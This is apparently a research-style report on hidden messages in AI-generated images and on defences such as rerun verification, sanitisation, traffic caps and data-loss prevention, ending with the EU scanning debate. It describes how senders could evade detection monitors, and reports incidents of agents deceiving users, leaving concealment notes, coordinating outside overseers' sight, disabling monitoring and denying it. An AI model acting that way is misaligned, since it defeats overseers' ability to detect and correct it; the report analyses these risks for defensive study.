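The security proofs assume a shared secret, a sender who controls the random choices, and a recipient who can decode the file. How easily an agent could meet these conditions depends partly on whether it calls a company's image service or runs a downloaded model on a computer it controls.

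Sharing a secret key is a problem in both cases. Rippin and C. (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that leading models can understand and build sophisticated hiding schemes, but have limited success in independently settling on compatible schemes and keys. Two copies of one model might happen to choose the same key, but a monitor could ask a third copy to choose a key and might get the same one. Agents could also get a key from a shared file or agree on one in earlier messages. If they run on a company's computers, the company can search those files and messages, but nobody does this on a computer that only its owner inspects. A person directing both agents can simply give them a key.

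Whether an agent can control the random numbers used to generate a picture depends largely on who runs the image model. An image service normally chooses them itself and can record them. The agent receives only the finished picture, so it can't use the generative schemes that come with security proofs. It could request pictures until one happened to fit its message, but conveying 20 bits this way would take about a million requests, which would cost $35,000 at Google's price and be easy to spot in the provider's records. Some generators let users choose the *seed*, a number from which the software derives all its random numbers. A 32-bit seed can convey at most 32 bits per picture, and the provider can record the seed too.

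An agent that runs a downloaded model can set the random numbers itself, and the model's maker has no record of them. The computer's owner, usually the person or company that deployed the agent, might have a record because they can log what runs there. The records will be missing if the owner doesn't keep them or is the one who wants the message sent.

The recipient usually needs the sender's image model to extract a message hidden in a generated picture. If the model is downloadable, a second agent can run its own copy. Companies that keep their models private generally give customers no way to run them backwards, so a picture from such a service would be hard to decode even if the sender had somehow controlled the random numbers used to generate it. Agents do have an advantage over people who post on social networks, because they can often pass files to each other directly, without a website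 compressing or resizing them.

An agent can also alter a finished picture from either source. If the picture came from a service, the provider's records may help an investigator recover the original and find the changes.

### Running the model again

In the usual security proofs, the monitor does not know the random numbers used to generate the output. A provider that recorded them can run the model again with the same input and seed and check whether it gets the same output.

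Research on this defence has focused on thieves who take over a language model's server and smuggle out the model's parameters, or *weights*, in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes logging every input, output and seed, then checking a random sample on a separate, trusted server. That server reads the prompt and the whole answer at once, calculates which token the recorded seed should have produced at each position, and compares it with the token the customer received. Because it doesn't have to generate the answer token by token, it can process three to five times as many tokens per second as normal generation. A mismatch at one position also doesn't affect the comparison at later ones.

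Honest answers don't always match, however. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and a busy server may use a different order from an idle one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its software always chose the most likely token. In their own tests, which used a shared seed and compared answers position by position, over 98% of tokens matched. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

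Tighter control of the equipment can remove the differences between runs. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics chip. A different type of chip changed the model's scores slightly. A cryptographic proof would avoid running the model twice, but is still far too slow for routine use. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running a 70-billion-parameter model once in a form that could be proved, and then proving a sample of the steps, took about 13.9 hours.

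The remaining uncertainty limits how much a thief can hide. If the checker would accept any of |A| tokens at some position, the choice among them can convey at most log₂ |A| bits, so the limit for a whole answer is

Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

where the sum runs over every position t. If a 500-token answer has two acceptable tokens at 2% of its positions and one everywhere else, it can leak at most 10 bits.

In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, *Verifying LLM Inference* reports that its check reduced the data that could leak to less than 0.5% of traffic. It estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The one-day figure assumes that the thief can fill all the traffic with stolen data. A thief who was already hiding the data carefully would be slower to begin with, so the check would slow that thief down by less.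 And 0.5% of a terabyte is still 5 gigabytes a day, enough for passwords or private documents.

The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The system classifies single tokens. If the rates are also per token, a 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at a rate of 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any.

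Checking a small sample can be enough when many answers carry stolen data. At two kilobytes per answer, a terabyte of output is 500 million answers. If 1% of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 that do. The method assumes that the thief can neither predict which answers the provider will check nor tamper with the logs or the checking server, and that no data leaves by another route.

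### Slow leaks

A thief can leak so little of a model's weights in each answer that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines the evidence from successive answers. Counting answers with mismatches isn't enough, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers had at least one, depending on the model. The monitor also considers how clearly the recorded random numbers favoured the expected token. Rounding error probably explains a mismatch between two nearly tied tokens, but it is a less likely explanation when the expected token was well ahead.

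The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to about 915.

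The researchers set the alarm to go off at a score of 200. A theorem guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for a possible error in q raises that limit to 1 in 100. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate q.

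When the sender didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated leak, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A sender who knows the seed can keep to the near-ties where honest mismatches are common. The researchers tested three leak rates of this kind for each model, and these are the results for the highest:

| Model | Bits leaked per token | Leaks caught within 250 answers |
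|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models send each token through only some of their components. They produced three to four times as many mismatches per token when nothing was being leaked, which made the leak harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design caused the difference.

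The monitor raised no false alarms in any of these tests. An alarm based on the earlier paper's classifier went off for almost all honest traffic and missed every leak by a sender without the seed. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier paper left open how to combine evidence over time. That paper's limit on how much can leak doesn't depend on detecting the sender who leaks.

The undetected leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B was very small. Its honest answers averaged about 280 tokens, so 250 answers of that length would leak roughly 265 bytes, about as much as one of Bauer and colleagues' pictures delivered. That is enough for several passwords, but leaking a one-terabyte model at the same rate would take nearly a trillion answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise say that such low rates could be enough to protect a whole model from theft, but would not protect small secrets.

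### What the check would miss

These systems can detect when a server departs from what the model would have written, but not when the model hides a message in its own words, because an honest second run would reproduce the same text, including the message. For an agent acting on its own, this gap matters more than the detection rates. *Verifying LLM Inference* acknowledges the gap in a footnote, which says it offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's "intended behavior".

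If an agent using an image service conveys a hidden message through its choice of prompt or seed, the picture will match the provider's records exactly. The provider's check can show only that the picture came from the agent's request.

All the measured limits on leaks are for text, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for images, audio or video. For images, *FARE* (2026) tries to determine from pictures whether a service is still running the model it had certified, and *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) tests whether a service uses the model it advertises. Either method might detect a substituted model, but neither checks for hidden data.

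*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) comes closer to what a provider would need. Its method picked the correct seed from about 100,000 candidates for 95% of 895 pictures that people had posted online along with the settings used to make them. An investigator might therefore be able to match a picture to a provider's records, but a correct match wouldn't rule out that someone had altered the picture.

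Checking pictures may be harder than checking text because rounding could slightly change many colour values. The checker would have to tolerate those changes, and a sender could hide a message within that tolerance. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million colour values. If the checker ignored the lowest binary digit of each, up to 393 kilobytes of hidden data could pass unnoticed, about 1,500 times Bauer and colleagues' payload. A provider that could reproduce its pictures exactly wouldn't need any tolerance.

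Agents also crop and caption pictures and combine them with material from the web. To check the final file, a company would have to repeat all those steps. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a system for such workflows that records the result of each live request and reuses it when the workflow runs again. The system repeats a disputed step several times and accepts the original result if the typical difference is small enough. A company could use the same approach for its agents' files, but it would have to trust the recorded inputs.

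Marks of origin could help a company decide which files to inspect. OpenAI marks pictures from Codex and its developer service too, and since July 2026 it has let organisations build its checker into their own software. If an agent is allowed to use only OpenAI's image service, an unmarked AI picture from that agent would be worth investigating, although ordinary editing might have removed the mark.

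### Do agents have a reason to hide messages?

An agent might send a hidden message because a person told it to. It might also conceal something without being asked, and there is evidence of this in text and code. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI testing organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. The catalogue includes only misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how common deception is. Anthropic's case studies include an agent that hid a change to computer code.

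OpenAI's first six reports under its new disclosure policy include similar behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that during the training of one model, agents left notes for later runs with instructions to conceal mistakes. In another case, agents that couldn't read each other's local files uploaded the files to public websites. As Forlini describes them, none of the six incidents involved a message hidden in an image, recording or video.

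The most serious case also involved no hidden media. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated through files and directory names in an internal software store, leaving messages in plain language that investigators could read afterwards. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring, which doesn't require a hidden message, and that one then denied it.

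Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Each run involved a single agent, and the company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and wasn't designed to find messages hidden in media.

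These reports are weak evidence that agents never hide messages in media. Investigators found the wiki posts and the notes because they were readable, and OpenAI's disclosure policy is voluntary. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also had little need for secrecy, because OpenAI wasn't running its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on those tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

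Better monitoring of text could give agents more reason to use pictures, although no published incident shows this happening. An agent would also have to keep the plan out of its written reasoning, or write it in a way that the monitor misinterpreted. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the monitors missed the one it considered most worrying because the model's reasoning led them to misclassify the systems under attack as simulated.

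## What can monitors do when inspection fails?

When pictures with hidden messages have exactly the same statistics as pictures without them, a better detector can't help the monitor. The monitor can still alter the files, limit how much data gets out, or look for evidence elsewhere, such as on devices or in people's behaviour. The first two measures can stop a message but don't reveal who sent it. Evidence from devices and behaviour can identify the sender, though often only after the message has arrived.

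### Cleaning every file

Sanitisation works because a decoding program usually needs more exact data than a person does. Making the sky in a beach photo one shade darker won't bother a viewer, but it may turn a hidden 0 into a 1. The monitor treats every picture alike, so nobody is falsely accused.

Social networks unintentionally disrupt hidden messages when they recompress uploads. Companies can do so deliberately with a method called *content disarm and reconstruction*. A gateway, the server through which files enter or leave a network, takes each file apart and builds a new one in a safer format. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* cites a version for JPEGs that removes metadata and anything else that isn't part of the image, then alters the pixels.

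The same paper reviews cleaners that use neural networks. One of them, SUDS, targets several hiding methods without knowing which one the sender used, and a successor uses a diffusion model to clean more complex pictures. Their designers mainly studied pictures hidden inside other pictures, which is a different problem from removing a short encrypted message from a generated picture.

### A test of gateway cleaning

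In December 2025, Frants and Agaian tested software for removing hidden messages from AI-generated pictures. The software adds a little random noise to each picture, calculates which small change would most disrupt a ready-made diffusion model's reconstruction of it, and makes that change. The model then removes the noise. In many diffusion schemes, the recipient has to retrace the generator's steps, so a change that disrupts one image model may also disrupt the recipient's. A refined version changes the red, green and blue values of each pixel together, which avoids coloured speckles.

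The researchers made 64 pictures, each 256 pixels wide, with Pulsar and a model that generates pictures of churches. They put 8,192 bytes of data into each picture, processed the pictures in several ways, and tried to read the data. The third column shows the typical change to a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, converted from the paper's quality scores.

| Processing | Messages stopped, out of 64 | Typical change to a colour value | Bits wrong, on average | Time per picture |
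|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 28.8% | 0.3 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 57 | 1.7 | 48.5% | 1.8 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 64 | 3.4 | 49.3% | 1.7 ms |
| Shrinking slightly and enlarging again | 38 | 3.9 | 48.2% | 2.0 ms |
| Slight blur | 8 | 3.1 | 47.1% | 2.1 ms |
| Stronger blur | 64 | 7.7 | 49.0% | 2.1 ms |
| Adding and removing noise only | 5 | 0.8 | 47.0% | 28 ms |
| Cleaner, basic version | 64 | 1.6 | 49.5% | 83 ms |
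| Cleaner, refined version | 63 | 1.2 | 48.6% | 83 ms |

The cleaner stopped almost every message and changed the pictures very little. Ordinary JPEG compression at quality 70 stopped every message in a fiftieth of the time, so the cleaner's advantage is that it damages the pictures less.

Even that comparison depends on how the researchers defined success. They counted a message as getting through if at most 48% of its bits were wrong, when random guessing would get 50% wrong. By this measure, 56 of the 64 messages got through the slight blur, with about 47% of the bits wrong. If the errors were random and equally common in every picture, then by Shannon's theorem the recipient could get at most about 20 bytes of reliable data from each blurred picture, compared with about 1,100 bytes from an untouched one. The blur therefore did much more harm to the messages than the count of 8 blocked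 messages suggests.

The cut-off also exaggerates the difference between light compression and the refined cleaner. Both left almost the same share of bits wrong, but by the 48% cut-off, seven messages counted as readable after compression and only one after cleaning.

### Would it work elsewhere?

Frants and Agaian tested only one hiding scheme and one image model, and their cleaner used the same model as the sender. A real gateway wouldn't know which model the sender had used. Even for this scheme and model, 64 pictures are a small sample. If the basic cleaner stopped 64 out of 64, its true success rate could still be as low as about 95%.

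The experiment probably understated how well the cleaner works, because the researchers passed the cleaned pictures straight to the decoding program without saving them as ordinary image files. Saving a file rounds each colour value to a whole number, which might have damaged the messages further.

A more serious limitation is that Pulsar's messages are fragile. In the tests by Bauer and colleagues, 40% of complete messages survived JPEG compression at quality 75, and 17% survived at quality 50. A company that relied on the Pulsar result and recompressed everything at quality 70 would let some of those messages through. The paper's introduction describes a comparison with several robust schemes, but the experiments include only Pulsar, so they don't show whether the cleaner would stop messages built to survive processing.

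Senders can also adapt to a cleaner, as they do to a detector. The paper notes that defenders may have to vary their models and add randomness, and leaves using several models at once to future work.

Cleaning can be worthwhile even if some messages get through, because it forces senders to give up some payload to make room for redundancy. If only 40% of messages arrive, the sender also has to post each one 2.5 times on average, and the extra posts may attract attention. However, cleaning can't remove information carried by the picture's subject. If two people have agreed that a picture of a lighthouse means "leave tonight", the message will survive any cleaning that keeps the lighthouse recognisable.

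### What cleaning costs

The computing required is manageable for a company. The test pictures were small, and a picture 1,024 pixels wide has 16 times as many pixels. If cleaning time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the company that sends out 2,000 images a day could clean them all in about 45 minutes on one graphics card. Cleaning the 3 billion images a week that people make with OpenAI's tools would keep about 6,600 cards busy around the clock. A large platform would probably choose recompression instead, which it already does to save storage.

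Cleaning can also destroy marks of origin. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* that re-encoding an upload may remove its signed metadata. The SynthID watermark should survive mild cleaning, but stronger cleaning is more likely to remove it. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization* cites research showing that generative AI can remove some invisible watermarks, but its own experiments don't include watermarked pictures.

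A gateway can avoid part of this loss by checking for watermarks and recording the result before it alters the picture. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run watermark detectors on most of the content people share online, so many files would go through this check anyway. But the next person to receive the cleaned file would have to trust the gateway's record.

Some files must not change at all. A radiologist may need to see a faint spot that cleaning software would treat as noise. A court may compare an exhibit's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with the one recorded when police seized it. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash and invalidates any digital signature on it.

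Organisations therefore have to exempt these files, and a thief who knows about the exemption may use it. A hospital that cleans every holiday photo but lets scans through unaltered leaves a gap, and those scans are large and sent in great numbers. It could limit the gap by sending unaltered scans only to approved clinics.

### Evidence outside the file

A proof of perfect security does not cover the sender's laptop. An investigator who finds the program and the key there may be able to read every message, as the FBI did with the Russian agents. Searching a device requires owning it or having legal authority, so this evidence usually comes only after the investigator has a suspect.

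Records held by other companies can help monitors find hidden messages that inspection misses. An image service may know which account requested a picture, and a platform knows who posted it and who opened it. Guan and colleagues point out that relying on generation services' records raises privacy concerns, that a service in another country may refuse to cooperate, and that no such record exists if someone runs a downloadable model at home.

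Timing can link a sender and a recipient who never write to each other. Suppose an account posts six pictures at irregular times, and another account opens every one of them within an hour. If the second account had a 10% chance of opening each picture that quickly for ordinary reasons, the chance of all six would be one in a million. On a platform with 100 million accounts, about 100 would still do it by coincidence, and devoted followers with notifications switched on would do it every time. A pattern like this might justify a closer look at an account that investigators already suspect, but searching the whole platform for it would mostly turn up fans.

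Companies can monitor who opens sensitive files. Somebody who wants to hide a customer list in a picture first has to open the list, and the company controls the system that stores it. Suppose that of the 2,000 pictures leaving a company each day, 40 come from people who opened restricted files within the previous hour. The security team can concentrate on those 40 without analyzing their pixels. Most of the 40 will be innocent, because some jobs involve both restricted files and pictures. The team can compare each sender with colleagues in the same job and check whether the picture went to a customer or to a private mailbox.

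Comparing data access with the sending of pictures works for AI agents too, and often better, because they leave fuller records. An agent that reads a payroll file while making pictures for a shop catalogue has done something odd, whatever the pictures contain. But a rule that covers only the previous hour will miss a thief who opens the data in March and sends the picture in June. To catch the thief, the company would have to keep its records for longer, and they would contain more innocent coincidences.

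### Data-loss prevention

Many companies use *data-loss prevention* software, which checks outgoing emails, uploads and files for confidential material. The simplest rules look for patterns, such as the 16 digits of most payment card numbers. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others. Only one random number in ten has the correct one, so testing it removes about 90% of the false alarms caused by other long numbers.

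Other rules detect particular documents. The company gives the software its confidential files, and the software divides each into short overlapping passages and stores a hash of each passage. If someone pastes three paragraphs of a secret contract into an email, many of the hashes will match, even if the rest of the email is new. Software can also look for labels such as "internal only", or read text in a screenshot.

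All of these rules work only if the software can read the confidential material. Encrypting a contract changes every passage, so no stored hash matches. A thief who sends the encrypted contract as an attachment may still trigger a rule against files that the software can't open. If the thief hides the same data inside a picture, that rule doesn't apply, because the file opens as a normal picture.

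Social platforms have the same problem with *perceptual hashes*, which they use to recognise copies of known harmful pictures. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash hardly changes when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, because it ignores small differences between pixels. Hidden messages are usually encoded in those differences. A newly generated picture also has no earlier copy to match.

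Data-loss prevention software can be more useful when it runs on the employee's computer. There it can read the contract before anyone encrypts it, and the company can block or record attempts to copy restricted text into an unapproved program. This protection covers only devices the company controls, so an employee can still photograph the screen with a private phone and take the data out without sending anything through the company's network.

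### Limits on outgoing data

A company that can't recognise stolen data can still limit the total amount of data that leaves. This limit works regardless of the hiding method, because a file can't carry more data than its own size.

Suppose a company lets each account send 20 pictures a day, each no larger than 2.5 megabytes. One account can then send out at most 50 megabytes a day through pictures, even if every byte is stolen data. The last column assumes that stolen data makes up 1% of each file, Böhme's upper estimate in 2010 of how much of a picture could be safely altered.

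| What the thief wants | Size | Minimum time if every byte is stolen | Time if 1% of each file is stolen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-page text document | 20 kilobytes | Same day | Same day |
| A customer database | 10 gigabytes | 200 days | 55 years |
| A large AI model's weights | 1 terabyte | 55 years | 5,500 years |

The cap protects the model's weights very well but barely protects the document. To keep the document in for even one day at the 1% rate, the company would have to allow less than 2 megabytes of pictures, which is less than a single picture of the maximum size. A password is smaller, so it would be even harder to keep in. At the payload that Bauer and colleagues measured, the most careful sender would need four days to get the document out, so the cap would hardly stop them.

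The database is harder to judge because a thief might compress it to a fifth of its size, which would reduce the minimum time from 200 days to 40, or take only the records of the thousand most valuable customers. The cap still gives the company time to notice the unusual access or the long run of pictures.

These figures are for one account. A thief who controls 1,000 accounts or AI agents can send out 50 gigabytes a day, enough to move the whole database in five hours and the weights in 20 days. The company also needs a cap on its total traffic that covers video, text and every other kind of file, or the thief will use whichever kind is left out.

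Caps work best where normal traffic is small. An accountant may never notice a limit of 20 pictures a day, but an agent that illustrates a catalogue might reach it in a few minutes. If the company allows that agent 5,000 pictures a day, its daily limit rises to 12.5 gigabytes, and the cap no longer guarantees that smuggling out the database would take more than a day. It would be safer to give the agent no access to the database.

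### Who can use which defence?

A social platform sees millions of senders but little of what happens on their devices. It can recompress every picture, limit how often accounts post, and look for links between accounts. Its usual moderation tools are much less useful here because a harmless picture with a hidden message doesn't visibly break any rule. According to Guan and colleagues, platforms typically combine automated classifiers, matching against known harmful pictures, and human review, all of which mainly judge the picture itself.

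Guan and colleagues propose a system for tracing the people who make pictures, but it could miss hidden messages. Image generators would embed a signed user ID in every picture. A classifier would then check posts for harmful combinations, such as an ordinary street scene with the caption "I know your address", and the system would decode the ID only if the post was harmful. The classifier scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Limiting decoding to harmful posts protects ordinary users, but a hidden message in a pleasant picture with a pleasant caption would not trigger a trace.

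Companies have more options because they own the network, most of the devices and the secrets. They can clean pictures, cap traffic, record access to restricted files and ban unapproved software, and they can tell employees about these measures in advance. They can also avoid the detection problem by giving fewer people access to the data. Their main difficulty is to keep the rules tolerable, since employees who can't send a large picture to a customer may start using private accounts, which the company can't see.

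States can search homes, order companies to hand over records and recruit informants. These powers work well against a named suspect. To find unknown offenders, a state may instead require or encourage services to scan everyone's messages, and this has led to a long dispute in the European Union.

### Scanning everyone's messages

The EU is negotiating a permanent law against child sexual abuse online, which opponents call "Chat Control". Under such a law, software can scan for known abuse images by matching, for new ones by classifying them, or for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The argument about the law applies to any proposal to find hidden messages by inspecting everyone, although the law isn't aimed at steganography.

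Opponents say that scanning burdens every user and misses offenders who take precautions. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed an open letter in September 2025, warning that the draft at the time would weaken security without meaningfully protecting children. *‘Danger to Democracy’*, by the campaigner Breyer, quotes the letter as saying that for unknown images, "all known algorithms are fundamentally susceptible to evasion". heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports that when the member states turned to voluntary scanning, experts welcomed the removal of mandatory on-device scanning but also objected to voluntary scanning.

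Supporters of scanning point to the offenders it does find. ECPAT International, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, says detection at scale lets platforms report abuse to the police, which starts investigations. A coalition of 247 organisations called such detection "indispensable" in Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026). The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, stressed this material's importance to criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

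This argument works only if many offenders are careless. If 95 out of 100 take no precautions and scanning finds 80% of those, it finds 76 of the 100, even if it misses every careful offender. The reports that lead to investigations show that at least some offenders are careless. The share who are careless is hard to measure because careful offenders are the least likely to be counted, and some careless ones may change their habits once they know about the scanning.

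The case for scanning is fairly strong for known abuse images, because matching makes few mistakes and many people may share the same file without thinking about detection. It is weaker for new images and grooming, where the software has to classify material it hasn't seen before and even a small error rate means flagging many innocent people. It hardly holds at all for hidden messages, because anyone who hides a message in a picture has already taken a precaution, and comparing the picture with known abuse images would find no match.

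A sender in the EU can currently avoid scanning without steganography by using end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The EU's temporary rules on scanning don't cover these messages. The previous rules expired on 3 April 2026, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Member states gave final approval to new rules on 23 July, as MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026) reports. The new rules let services choose to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

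The negotiators still disagree about the permanent law. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament wants compulsory searches, but only of particular suspects and, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), only with a judge's permission. At least nine countries want to let services search for known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament would allow searches only for known material, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

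The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, but this is now less certain. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow services to scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists signed another letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images online, told the Irish government that children would be at risk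 unless the negotiators agreed "without delay".

The talks are due to end on 8 December 2026, but Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. If they fail, the temporary rules will continue to apply until April 2028.
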